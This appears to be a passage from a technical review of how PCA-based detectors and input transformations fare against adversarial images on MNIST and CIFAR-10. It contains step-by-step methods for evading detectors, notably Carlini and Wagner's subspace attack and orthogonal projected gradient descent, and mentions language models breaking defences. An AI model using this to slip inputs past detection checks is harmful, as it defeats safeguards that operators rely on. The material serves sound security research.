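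That pattern doesn't fit the inverse-square-root rule, under which the contribution should keep growing towards the last component. It also means that the even-spread formula may overstate the effect of some attacks on the detector, since it assigns each of the lowest components a full share of the distortion. The size of the overstatement depends on the attack, since FGSM changes even pixels that a distortion-minimising attack might barely change.

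### Harmless noise also raises the score

The derivation doesn't assume that the perturbation fools a classifier. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10/255 per colour value has about the same length as the FGSM perturbation and on average spreads evenly over the components, so under the assumed variance it would also raise the score by 154. But noise is much less likely to change the label than an attack of the same size, so a grainy photograph could set off the detector even if it is classified correctly.

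The detector measures the perturbation's size within the tail, but the classifier's response also depends on its direction. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) illustrates this with an iterative attack confined to low-variance components. For CIFAR-10, these were the components left after removing the leading ones that account for 99% of the variance. The resulting perturbations looked random, but they fooled the classifier significantly more often than random noise of the same magnitude. The paper didn't compute the whitened-tail score, so its results don't show whether the detector would have distinguished these perturbations from the noise.

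Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROCs measure only how well the score separates adversarial images from clean ones. A better control would be to add noise of the same length as the adversarial perturbations to the clean images and compute the same score. If noisy images scored as high as adversarial ones, the detector would be responding to fine-grained noise in general. If adversarial images scored higher, that would be evidence that attacks put extra weight on the low-variance components.

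Cheng and colleagues published the experiment closest to this control. They added FGSM perturbations, Gaussian noise or uniform noise to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, at strengths from 1/255 to 8/255, and projected the resulting images onto the single component with the least variance. FGSM raised the variance along that component much closer to the theoretical maximum than the noise did.

This is evidence that FGSM favours at least one low-variance direction. But a perturbation can be closer to the theoretical maximum than noise is and still be far below it. To reach the maximum, it would have to lie entirely along that one component, where its squared coefficient would be 3,072 times that of an evenly spread perturbation. The comparison also covers only one of the 572 components that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, and it doesn't include attacks that minimise distortion.

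In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested how often their own detector misclassified noisy clean images as adversarial. The detector combined 32 coefficients from the end of the PCA tail with measurements of how sharply the classifier's loss curves around an image. They trained it on clean images without noise and tested it against eight attacks.

| Noise level added to clean images | AUROC, Gaussian noise | AUROC, uniform noise |
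|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 1/255 | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| 4/255 | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| 8/255 | 86.7% | 88.0% |
| 16/255 | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| 32/255 | 78.4% | 81.3% |

At 8/255, the noise matched the largest change per pixel that several of the attacks could make, and the detector still did much better than chance. Gaussian noise at that level has a distortion of about 1.7, more than the limit of 1 that Cheng and colleagues set for two of the eight attacks. A score based only on distortion within the tail would tend to rank noisy clean images above images from those two attacks. The loss-curvature measurements may have prevented this, so the result doesn't show how well the whitened-tail detector alone would handle noise.

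### An attempt to evade the detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested what happens when an attacker tries to keep the variance low. They added a logarithmic barrier, a standard way to keep an optimiser within a limit, to the attack's objective. If $b$ is the highest acceptable variance, a typical barrier is

$$-\log\left(b - v(x')\right).$$

When $v(x')$ is well below $b$, this term has little effect. As $v(x')$ approaches $b$, the term grows without bound, so gradient descent moves back towards smaller values of $v(x')$. The attacker therefore has to change the label while keeping the tail close to normal.

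This attack got no MNIST digits past the detector and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images. Hendrycks and Gimpel had therefore also tested attackers who took the defence into account, but the result depends on the search they used, and a failed search doesn't prove that no successful adversarial image exists. A barrier is especially hard to use on MNIST, because a change of 0.01 on the border can raise the variance from almost nothing to about ten million. An ordinary step would go past the limit, where the logarithm is undefined. The difficulty in these few directions is little evidence of how easily an attacker could fool the classifier through the others.

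An attack also does not have to raise the variance. The derivation assumed that the shifts are unrelated to the image's existing coefficients, but an attacker can choose shifts that oppose them. For example, shifting a whitened coefficient of 2 by −2 brings it to zero and lowers its contribution to the score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel presented the whitened-tail test as the best of three detectors. The other two used the network's output probabilities and a reconstruction of the image. They cautioned that future attacks might bypass each detector and suggested combining several defences. In a preliminary experiment, they squared the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, blurred them slightly and took the square root. This often stopped an adversarial image from fooling the network. An attacker who anticipated the blur could still succeed, but the L2 norm had to increase by 35% on average.

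## How attackers defeated the whitened-coefficient detector

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten published methods of detecting adversarial images, including the whitened-tail detector, and evaded all of them. They first tested the whitened-tail detector against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. It detected these attacks on MNIST, but mainly because of how the digits are positioned in the images.

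### The black border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner started by measuring how heavily a set of $N$ images uses each principal component. Their score for component $j$ is the average size of the images' coordinates along it:

$$S(j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|u_j^\top(x_i - \mu)\right|.$$

They computed this score for clean digits and for digits altered by the C&W attack. The two sets had the same scores on the first components, but the adversarial scores were much higher on the last components, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported.

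They then looked for the cause. Each MNIST digit sits in the middle of a larger frame, which leaves a margin. The top two rows of pixels are completely black in 99.9% of the images, and so are the two columns at either side. The bottom row is black in 99%. The last 74 components, which have practically no variance, consist mostly of these border pixels. Among the first 710 components, the difference between clean and adversarial digits was much smaller, and was slight even on components 700 to 710.

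Attacks change pixels that never vary because neural networks generally respond to them, unlike the SVMs that Tanay and Griffin trained, which gave such pixels no weight. In a fully connected network, training adjusts each first-layer weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies. If that pixel is always zero, the weight keeps its random starting value unless a penalty shrinks it. A convolutional network applies the same filters to the border as to the centre. In both kinds of network, the gradient at a border pixel is usually nonzero, so FGSM moves the pixel by a full step, however small the gradient is.

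The border also explains the ten billion standard deviations that Hendrycks and Gimpel reported for FGSM on MNIST. If their step of 10/255 brightens half of the border pixels and clipping leaves the rest black, the detector's tiny constant turns that change into a score of about 70 million. That score is ten billion standard deviations away only if the clean scores have a standard deviation of about 0.007 or less.

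Carlini and Wagner pointed out that an attacker could avoid most of this signal by leaving the border unchanged. They concluded that the detector was responding to a quirk of MNIST, not to an intrinsic property of adversarial images.

### No detectable difference on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 consists of photographs, which have no black margin. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the comparison on this dataset, they found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Hendrycks and Gimpel, however, had reported an AUROC of 92.8% for detecting their iterative attack there.

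The likely explanation is that the C&W attack changes the images much less. It needed a mean L2 distortion of only 0.169 on Carlini and Wagner's network, while Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack had a mean of 0.43 in another experiment with the same step size and regularisation. In that experiment, the absolute changes to the 3,072 colour values added up to 23.4 on average. With a distortion of 0.43, the sum can be at most 23.8, and only if every value changes equally. The iterative attack must therefore have changed nearly every value by a similar amount, about 2/255, much like a weak version of FGSM.

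The detector's score rises with the square of the distortion. The table shows the estimated increase for each attack if the perturbation spreads evenly over the components and the tail variance is 0.000022, the value implied by FGSM's measured effect.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Distortion | Estimated increase in score | Increase in clean standard deviations | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.17 | 71 | 35 | AUROC 100% |
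| Iterative | 0.43 | 2.7 | 1.3 | AUROC 92.8% |
| C&W | 0.169 | 0.4 | 0.2 | No detectable difference in $S(j)$ |

The attacks also targeted different networks, and some networks are easier to fool than others. In 2016 the C&W attack's mean distortion on an earlier CIFAR-10 network was 0.33, still less than the iterative attack's 0.43.

$S(j)$ is also less sensitive than the detector's own score. If a component's coordinates follow a normal distribution and an attack raises their variance by 42%, their average absolute value rises by only 19%, which is easy to miss on a plot of components whose variances differ by orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner gave no AUROC for this comparison, so the detector may still do somewhat better than chance against the C&W attack on photographs, although an attacker who knows about the detector can remove even that advantage.

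### An attack that leaves the tail unchanged

The detector ignores an image's first $k$ coordinates. Carlini and Wagner found that they could make adversarial images by changing only the first components, and that the detector did not flag them. With the C&W objective, the search can run as follows.

1. Run PCA on the training images and put the first $K$ components into a matrix $U_K$, with $K$ no larger than $k$.
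2. Give the attacker $K$ adjustable numbers $z$, all starting at zero, and set $x' = x + U_K z$.
3. Compute the gradient of $\|z\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x + U_K z)$ with respect to $z$, which is $2z + c\,U_K^\top \nabla \ell(x')$, and move $z$ a small step in the opposite direction.
4. Repeat until the search settles, then adjust $c$ by binary search and keep the shortest perturbation that changes the label.

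The length of $z$ equals the distortion, because the components are orthogonal unit vectors. For the same reason, every tail component $u_i$ is orthogonal to all the columns of $U_K$. The image's coordinate along it is therefore

$$u_i^\top(x' - \mu) = u_i^\top(x - \mu) + u_i^\top U_K z = u_i^\top(x - \mu).$$

The attack leaves every tail coefficient unchanged, so the detector's score does not change either, apart from the effect of pixel limits. In the two-pixel example from the first section, this attacker would brighten or darken both pixels by the same amount, so the difference between them, the low-variance coordinate, would stay the same.

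If the test set includes each adversarial image's clean original, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's did, the two groups have identical scores and the AUROC is exactly 50%. Changing the threshold or the whitening constant would not help, nor would replacing the variance with another function of the tail coefficients, because the attack leaves those coefficients unchanged.

Avoiding the last components requires a longer perturbation. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the length of the shortest successful perturbation grows from $|s(x)|/\|w\|$ to $|s(x)|/\|U_K^\top w\|$. If the weight is spread evenly over all the components, avoiding the last 84 on MNIST makes the perturbation about 6% longer, and avoiding the last 572 on CIFAR-10 makes it 11% longer. The increase is much larger for a classifier that relies mainly on the last components. In the earlier example with weights $(1, 20)$, confining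 the attack to the high-variance direction raises the required distortion from 0.1 to 2.

Carlini and Wagner reported that an attacker without the detector's parameters could break it too. Such an attacker can estimate the components from similar images, but small errors will put part of the perturbation in the detector's actual tail. Choosing $K$ well below $k$ leaves some room for error on photographs, where neighbouring components often have nearly equal variances and are hard to tell apart.

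On MNIST the attacker has an additional advantage. A pixel $p$ that is black in every training image has a row of zeros in the covariance matrix $C$. Every component satisfies $Cu = \lambda u$, and on that row the equation becomes

$$0 = \lambda u_p.$$

So any component with positive variance is exactly zero at an always-black pixel, and the search leaves these pixels unchanged without any rule about the border. Components estimated from a different sample of digits are also zero at such a pixel, as long as it is black throughout that sample.

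### Attacking a classifier behind a projection

An attacker doesn't always have to impose the restriction. Suppose that a defender projects images onto the first $K$ components before classifying them, so that the loss depends on an image only through $U_K^\top(x - \mu)$. Write this loss as $g(U_K^\top(x - \mu))$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x\, g\left(U_K^\top(x - \mu)\right) = U_K\, \nabla g,$$

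which is a combination of the first $K$ components. The gradient of the squared distortion is $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation so far. Gradient descent begins with $\delta = 0$, so its first step stays within the span of those components. If $\delta$ is in the span before any later step, both gradients are too, and the step cannot take it out.

The same conclusion holds for the shortest perturbation, however the attacker finds it. Any part of $\delta$ outside the span adds length without affecting the classifier, so the shortest successful perturbation lies within the span. The whitened-tail detector therefore adds no protection against this attack to a projected classifier if the projection keeps only components that the detector ignores. Carlini and Wagner treated the projection as the stronger of the two defences for this reason, and mostly measured how much distortion it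 forces on an attacker.

If the classifier uses all the pixels, the attacker can apply the projection to the perturbation instead. The classifier then receives $x + U_K U_K^\top \delta$, so its gradient with respect to $\delta$ again lies in the span.

The argument depends on how the attack measures and uses the gradient. FGSM keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and the resulting pattern of equal steps generally isn't a combination of the first $K$ components, even if the gradient is. An FGSM attack on a projected classifier can therefore disturb the tail coefficients and set off the detector.

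### Keeping the pixels in range

The algebra assumes that an attacker can move an image any distance in any direction, but pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. If $x + U_K z$ has values outside this range, clipping them adds a second change $r$ to the image, and $r$ need not lie in the span of the columns of $U_K$. The coefficient along tail component $i$ then shifts by $u_i^\top r$.

Clipping is unlikely to matter on CIFAR-10. The original image is within the valid pixel range, so clipping cannot move a pixel by more than the attack did, and the change it makes, $r$, is never longer than the perturbation. Suppose $r$ is a tenth as long as an average C&W perturbation, or about 0.017. If it spreads evenly over the components, it raises the detector's score by roughly 0.004, compared with a standard deviation of 2.05 in the scores of clean images.

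Clipping is a bigger problem on MNIST, because most pixels in a digit image are exactly black and an attack cannot darken them. The always-black border is unaffected, since the perturbation is zero there. But clipping changes the perturbation in the black background nearer the digit, which can disturb the few tail components with tiny but nonzero variance. Whitening magnifies even small changes along these components, so the exact argument fails and the score could rise noticeably.

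An attacker can satisfy both conditions by repeatedly clipping the pixels and restoring the original tail coefficients. The images within the pixel range form a convex set, as do the images with the original tail coefficients. Both sets contain the original image, so the process converges to an image in both. That image may be too close to the original to fool the classifier, in which case the attacker has to search for another one that satisfies both conditions.

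The C&W attack doesn't need to clip, because its tanh formula keeps every pixel in range. In the published code, Carlini's *l2_attack.py* (2016), this formula multiplies each pixel's gradient by the local slope of the tanh curve, which is about a million times smaller for a black pixel than for a mid-grey one. The code then uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each pixel's steps separately and so largely undoes the difference in slope. Because the tanh scaling and Adam's rescaling both treat pixels individually, the search steps can leave the span even on a projected classifier.

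For a projected classifier, when no pixel is at its limit, the objective can be at a minimum only if $2\delta + c\,\nabla\ell = 0$, which puts the perturbation in the span of the first $K$ components. A fully converged search therefore leaves the tail unchanged, whatever path it took, unless pixel limits interfere. A search that stops early may leave small traces in the tail.

### Why the logarithmic barriers failed

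Hendrycks and Gimpel had tried to evade their own detector and mostly failed, although their condition was weaker than keeping the tail unchanged. Their barriers only required the detector's score to stay within one standard deviation of the clean images' average. If a clean image starts within this band, any adversarial image with the same tail also satisfies the barriers. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial images with unchanged tails, so the most plausible explanation is that the barrier search missed solutions. This isn't proven for any particular case, because Carlini and Wagner attacked different networks.

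This was probably because the barriers made the optimisation very badly scaled. On MNIST, if the clean scores have a standard deviation of about 0.007, staying within the band means changing an always-black pixel by less than a thousandth of a grey level. The attack used steps of a whole grey level, 1/255, and much smaller steps would have made almost no progress in changing the label. The subspace search removes the tightly constrained directions, so the attacker can take ordinary steps in the remaining ones.

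On CIFAR-10 the band was wide. Clean images had a mean score of 1.46 and a standard deviation of 2.05, so the upper limit was 3.51. The lower limit was negative, so it had no effect. A C&W perturbation would raise the score by about 0.4, and most photographs could be perturbed that much and stay below the upper limit. Some textured photographs start above 3.51, where the logarithm is undefined. But at most half of any set of numbers can lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so these images alone cannot explain why the search failed on 92% of the photographs.

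The step size may have been a problem here too. If each step changed every colour value by 1/255, as in the iterative version of FGSM, one step had a distortion of 0.22, which is more than the C&W attack's average for the whole perturbation.

Carlini and Wagner had a similar failure with another detector in the same study. Feinman and colleagues had built a test that runs a network many times with random units switched off and flags images on which the predictions disagree. Carlini and Wagner first added this measure of disagreement to the classifier's loss, but the test still caught 60% of the adversarial images. The measure depended on probabilities, so no single weighting worked throughout the search. They then dropped the measure and required several fixed copies of the network, each with different units switched off, to give the wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

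### What any residual test misses

The same weakness affects a wide family of detectors. Many of them fit a subspace to normal data and score a new input by its residual, the part that the subspace cannot reproduce. With principal components, the squared residual is

$$R(x) = \left\|(I - U_K U_K^\top)(x - \mu)\right\|_2^2.$$

This equals the sum of the squared coordinates along all the discarded components. The whitened-tail detector uses the same coordinates but rescales them and takes their variance. Any perturbation within the span of $U_K$ leaves both scores unchanged, whatever its size.

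Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, proved that an input can be arbitrarily far from every normal example and still have zero residual. They start with a normal data point and project it onto the subspace, where its residual is zero. They then move the projected point along the subspace by a vector $a$. The residual remains zero, while the squared distance from the original point is at least $\|a\|^2$. If the projected point lies on the outer edge of the projected data and $a$ points outward, the distance from all the other data grows as well.

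Suppose all the normal points in a two-dimensional dataset lie on the diagonal, such as $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. A one-component PCA keeps the diagonal, so it reproduces $(1000, 1000)$ perfectly, although nothing like that point was in the data. It reproduces $(1, 2)$ with some error, so $(1, 2)$ looks more anomalous.

The limits on pixel values give the defender no useful protection. They cap the distance between any two CIFAR-10 images at about 55, but the C&W attack needs an average distortion of only 0.169.

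Bouman and Heskes extended the proof to linear autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it using only linear operations. They also gave examples of non-linear autoencoders that reproduce points far from their training data.

The residual remains in common use. *SubspaceAD* (2026) scores image patches for anomalies by the squared PCA residual of their features. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses reconstruction error to detect inputs unlike the training data. The residual can work well for accidental anomalies, since nothing steers them into the subspace, but an attacker can deliberately steer a change into the subspace, where the residual doesn't measure it. When the test uses a network's features, the attacker must also find pixels that produce the desired change in those features. This is harder, but it doesn't remove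 the blind spot.

Changes inside a subspace can still be detectable. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses projections to defend software that controls mobile networks against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and later triggers with a chosen input. A linear projection could not remove the changes that lay inside the subspace, but a small neural network trained to recognise them reached an AUROC of 100% on all four families of attack.

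For images, adding a whitened distance measured inside the subspace may not help a defender much, because ordinary images vary a great deal there. Along a component with a variance of 1, a perturbation of length 0.169 is a shift of only 0.17 standard deviations, far too small to stand out in a single image. Bouman and Heskes also caution that distances within the compressed space don't always reveal anomalies in practice.

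### Testing a detector against an informed attacker

Another of the ten detectors shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Grosse and colleagues trained a network with an extra output class for adversarial images. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, it detected 98.5% of C&W attacks on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network and its extra class together, they succeeded every time, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. On CIFAR-10, the network did poorly even against an attack that ignored the defence, detecting 70% of the adversarial images but also flagging 40% of the clean ones.

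Carlini and Wagner recommended that defenders test on more than MNIST, use a strong iterative attack as well as FGSM, and build a loss that targets the classifier and the detector together. They also wanted papers to report the mean distortion and the share of attacks caught when the detector flags 1% of clean images. A detector with an AUROC of 92.8% would catch only about 40% of attacks at that threshold if clean and adversarial scores followed bell curves of equal width.

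The barrier experiment shows why an adaptive test also needs an effective search. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on training detectors, makes this a condition of a credible evaluation. It recommends attacking each detector directly, checking the limits on the perturbation, and reporting how often the attack succeeds, so that the failure of a weak attack isn't mistaken for evidence of a strong defence.

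According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they examined, published between 2018 and 2020, using adaptive attacks. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so passing a standard set of attacks isn't enough to show that a defence is robust.

One general method does address the problem of weighting two losses. In 2021 Bryniarski and colleagues proposed orthogonal projected gradient descent. Let $g_f$ be the gradient that helps to fool the classifier and $g_d$ the gradient of the detector's score. While the image still has its correct label, the attacker removes from $g_f$ the part that affects the detector:

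$$g_f - \frac{g_f^\top g_d}{\|g_d\|^2}\,g_d.$$

A very small step in this direction barely changes the detector's score, and the attacker has no constant to tune. Once the label is wrong, the attacker can lower the detector's score in the same way, using only the part of $g_d$ orthogonal to $g_f$.

The subspace attack applies a stricter version of this idea. The gradient of the whitened-tail score always lies in the span of the tail components, so an attacker who knows these components can make the perturbation orthogonal to all of them, and therefore to the gradient at every point. A step orthogonal only to the current gradient can still move along tail components, and on MNIST the score curves so sharply along some of these that even a short step could raise it.

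*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) applies several of these lessons to a detector based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. It counts an attack as successful only if the image fools the classifier and gets past the detector. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of the images and half of those escape detection, the joint success rate is 40% and the defended system's robust accuracy is 60%. Reporting only the classifier's errors or only the detector's misses would be misleading.

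One component of this system alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23% under a white-box attack when the detector flagged 5% of clean images. Adding a second component raised this to about 93%. The evaluation tried three weightings of the two losses with five runs each, and also used orthogonal projected gradient descent and an attack that needs no gradients. This was a much more demanding test than the logarithmic barriers. However, the higher accuracy was measured only against these attacks, and one fitted to the combined system might lower it.

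Weak evaluations may persist partly because fitting an attack to each defence takes expert time. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this work. One agent broke 75% of the simplified, homework-style defences but only 13% of those taken from real research code. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025, and language models have improved greatly since then.

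## Defending by removing or shrinking low-variance components

The whitened-tail detector measures an image's low-variance components but doesn't change the classifier. In *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017) changed the classifier by transforming its training images so that it could no longer use the low-variance components, or could use them only with very large weights. As explained earlier, this should force an attacker to use larger perturbations.

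### Transforming the images before training

The method works with any classifier. After subtracting the mean image, the defender takes three steps:

1. Choose a matrix $B$ using only the training images.
2. Train a classifier $g$ on the transformed images $Bx$.
3. Transform every new image in the same way, so that the complete classifier is $f(x) = g(Bx)$.

The projection defence uses $B = U_K^\top$, which turns an image into its first $K$ PCA coordinates. Using $B = U_K U_K^\top$ instead discards the same components but rotates the result back into pixels, which a convolutional network requires. An SVM learns the same classifier from either version.

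Anti-whitening keeps all the components and exaggerates the differences between them:

$$B = \Lambda^{c/2} U^\top, \qquad c > 0.$$

This multiplies coordinate $i$ by $\lambda_i^{c/2}$, so $c = 2$ multiplies each coordinate by its variance. In the two-pixel example from the first section, the shared brightness had variance 100 and the difference between the pixels had variance 1. With $c = 2$, brightening both pixels by 3 moves the transformed image by 424, while changing them by 3 in opposite directions moves it by only 4.2. Whitening instead magnified the opposite changes relative to the shared one.

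An SVM or a fully connected network already starts with a linear transformation, so it could learn small weights on the low-variance components without an added transformation $B$. Bhagoji and colleagues argued that ordinary training does not favor such weights, because it optimizes for accuracy rather than robustness. They also warned that on a fixed set of images, some choice of $B$ will produce almost any classifier that does better than chance. The defender therefore needs a systematic rule for choosing $B$, such as PCA.

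### The effect on a support vector machine

For an SVM, the effect of $B$ can be worked out exactly. Let $u$ be the weights on the transformed image and $y_k = \pm 1$ the label of training image $x_k$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u\|^2 + \gamma \sum_k \max\left(0,\; 1 - y_k(u^\top B x_k + b)\right),$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much training errors matter compared with large weights. On the original pixels, the classifier's weights are $w = B^\top u$. If $B$ is invertible, substituting $w$ leaves the sum unchanged and turns the penalty on large weights into

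$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top (B^\top B)^{-1} w.$$

With anti-whitening, $B^\top B = U\Lambda^c U^\top$. If $w_i$ is the weight on component $i$, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{w_i^2}{\lambda_i^{\,c}}.$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives the ordinary SVM penalty, and $c = -1$ gives the penalty after whitening. Projection is the extreme case, in which the discarded components must have zero weight.

Suppose two components have variances of 1 and 0.0001, so they need weights of 1 and 100 to influence the score equally. The table compares the penalties on these weights, omitting the factor of one half.

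| Transformation | Cost of the high-variance component | Cost of the low-variance component |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening ($c = -1$) | 1 | 1 |
| None ($c = 0$) | 1 | 10,000 |
| Anti-whitening, $c = 1$ | 1 | 100 million |
| Anti-whitening, $c = 2$ | 1 | 1 trillion |
| Projection onto the first component | 1 | Not allowed |

Anti-whitening raises the penalty for using low-variance components relative to high-variance ones, whereas changing the strength of ordinary regularisation scales both penalties by the same factor. An SVM trained after anti-whitening can still use a low-variance component, but only if doing so greatly reduces training error.

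### The effect on a neural network

Many networks have no explicit penalty on large weights, so the SVM calculation does not carry over directly. The speed of learning gives another reason to expect an effect. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, give the formula for a linear model trained by gradient descent on squared error. After time $t$, the weight on component $i$ is

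$$w_i(t) = e^{-\lambda_i t}\, w_i(0) + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\right) w_i^\star,$$

where $w_i(0)$ is its random starting value and $w_i^\star$ is the value that minimises the training error. High-variance components therefore reach their final weights first. If one component has a hundredth of another's variance, the model learns its weight a hundred times more slowly.

Anti-whitening changes the variance along component $i$ from $\lambda_i$ to $\lambda_i^{1+c}$. With $c = 2$, if one component starts with a hundredth of another's variance, the model learns to use it a million times more slowly, so training usually ends before the model has made much use of it. After whitening, the model learns to use both at the same speed.

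In an untransformed network, weights on components with almost no variance stay near their random starting values, and an attacker can still use them. The weights on MNIST's black border pixels are an example. Projection removes these weights, and anti-whitening makes their effect tiny. Some of the benefit for fully connected networks may therefore come from removing or shrinking the effect of leftover random weights rather than learned ones.

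### Results against attackers who know the defence

Bhagoji and colleagues tested their defence mainly on MNIST. In their white-box tests, they treated $B$ as the first layer of the classifier and attacked the whole system, so these attacks were adaptive. For a linear SVM, the shortest successful perturbation has an exact formula if we ignore pixel limits. The success rates below cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

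At a distortion of 0.5, the white-box attack succeeded on 99% of digits against the undefended SVM and on about 20% with $K = 80$. The distortion needed to fool the SVM on half of the test digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95. Attackers who did not know about the projection succeeded on only 2% of digits at a distortion of 0.5. Most of their perturbations presumably lay in components that the projection discarded.

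It isn't clear how much of this gain requires PCA. In their plot comparing accuracy with robustness, Bhagoji and colleagues use a single regularisation constant, 1. In Tanay and Griffin's experiment on 3s and 7s, an SVM with that constant overfitted, and stronger regularisation moved its weight away from low-variance components. The two set-ups differ, but an SVM with stronger ordinary regularisation would have been a fairer baseline.

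The neural network had two hidden layers of 100 units each. Bhagoji and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, with a single step along the gradient scaled to a fixed L2 length, and with the untargeted C&W attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Size of change | No defence | $K = 40$ | Anti-whitening, $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | L2 distortion 1.0 | 41% | 17% | 17% |
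| One gradient step | L2 distortion 1.5 | 72% | 39% | 34% |
| FGSM | 0.05 per pixel | 42% | 10% | No figure |
| FGSM | 0.11 per pixel | 92% | 49% | No figure |
| C&W | L2 distortion 1.0 | 65% | 30% | No figure |
| C&W | L2 distortion 1.5 | 90% | 64% | No figure |

The gain is smaller than for the SVM. With the projection, the attacks had to change the digits 1.5 to 2.2 times as much to succeed on 60% of them. The factor was 1.7 for the C&W attack, the strongest of the three.

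Anti-whitening did slightly better than projection, raising the distortion the single gradient step needed by a factor of 1.7 instead of 1.5. Bhagoji and colleagues reported no C&W results for it. At a distortion of 1.0, the C&W attack succeeded nearly twice as often as the single step against the projected network, so the figures for anti-whitening probably overstate its protection too. Anti-whitening can also be reversed if no component has zero variance, so a network trained for long enough could learn weights large enough to undo it.

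The defence also worked, though less well, on data that aren't images. Bhagoji and colleagues trained an SVM to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from 561 measurements by a smartphone's motion sensors. Keeping only 70 components raised the distortion needed for attacks to succeed 90% of the time from 0.65 to 0.93, a factor of 1.4. Accuracy on clean data fell from 96.7% to 94.4%.

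### The cost in accuracy

On MNIST the classifiers lost little accuracy even when the projection removed most of the components.

| Components kept | Fully connected network | Linear SVM |
|---|---|---|
| No PCA | 97.5% | 91.5% |
| 784 | 97.3% | 91.5% |
| 331 | 97.4% | 91.4% |
| 100 | 97.4% | 90.9% |
| 80 | 97.3% | 90.6% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 90.5% |
| 40 | 96.7% | 89.0% |

Keeping all 784 components only rotates the images, which made almost no difference to accuracy. The first 331 components contain 99% of the variance. For the SVM, Bhagoji and colleagues found the best compromise between accuracy and robustness at 60 to 80 components. With fewer, accuracy fell with essentially no further gain in robustness. The network's accuracy was 97.3% with anti-whitening at $c = 2$, compared with 96.7% with projection onto 40 components.

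The defense adds little computation. The defender has to find the components once and train a new classifier. After that, projecting an MNIST digit onto 40 components takes about 31,000 multiplications.

The defence's main limitation was its small effect on convolutional networks. Bhagoji and colleagues trained one with four convolutional layers, which labelled 98.9% of clean digits correctly, and reported that PCA made it only marginally more secure. They suggested that the projection removes some of the local detail that convolutional layers use. Their appendix describes the network but gives no figures for the attacks.

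### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

Carlini and Wagner tested the projection defence again in 2017 by rebuilding the fully connected network with 26 values of $K$, from 9 to 784. They ran targeted white-box attacks on each version and measured the mean distortion needed to fool it. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool, requiring nearly three times as much distortion as the one with all 784. Networks with more than 25 components were at least 97% accurate, while those with fewer were less accurate.

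This gain was larger than the 1.7 times that Bhagoji and colleagues had measured with the C&W attack. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner kept fewer components, chose the target labels in advance and averaged the distortion over all the images.

They then compared the best projected network with ordinary convolutional networks with no defence. Almost all of the convolutional networks were harder to fool, and a standard one was also more accurate, at 99.5%. Where a convolutional network can be used, switching to one therefore improves both accuracy and robustness more than adding a projection to a fully connected network does.

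To test whether projection would make a convolutional network even more robust, Carlini and Wagner projected the digits onto the first $K$ components, turned them back into images and trained one on the result. Its accuracy was 99% with at least 25 components, but it was no more robust than one trained on the original digits. This agrees with what Bhagoji and colleagues had found.

The lack of any gain is surprising at first. Let $P = U_K U_K^\top$ be the projection, and suppose that the classifier $g$ stays fixed. The complete system then sees

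$$P(x + \delta) = Px + P\delta, \qquad \|P\delta\| \leq \|\delta\|.$$

A perturbation that fools the system must therefore be at least as long as the shortest one that fools $g$ at the projected image $Px$. If $x$ lies within the kept components, so that $Px = x$, adding the projection can't make a fixed classifier easier to fool.

However, Carlini and Wagner trained a new network on the projected images, so the classifier did not stay fixed. The new network may have become more sensitive along the remaining components. Alternatively, the shortest attacks on the original convolutional network may already have lain mostly within those components, so the projection hardly limited the attacker. Testing the original network with the projection applied to its inputs, without retraining, would help distinguish the two explanations.

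Carlini and Wagner concluded that the defence was not secure against white-box attacks, but Bhagoji and colleagues had not claimed that it was. They wrote that known attacks would still succeed and that they aimed to move the nearest adversarial image farther away. Both groups found that the defence did this for fully connected networks on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner's re-test is more damaging to the claim that the method works across different kinds of classifier, since convolutional networks are the usual choice for images.

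*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) still lists dimension reduction among methods that process an image before classification, and gives its best accuracy on MNIST as 98.6%. Accuracy on MNIST is a poor guide to how well such a defence works, since an ordinary convolutional network may be harder to fool than the defended one.

### Whitening the input has the opposite effect

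Engineers have often whitened data before training to speed up learning. Whitening also removes the extra penalty for using low-variance components, as the SVM calculation shows. Tanay and Griffin could fool a whitened SVM with a distortion of around $10^{-18}$, an extreme case caused partly by rounding errors.

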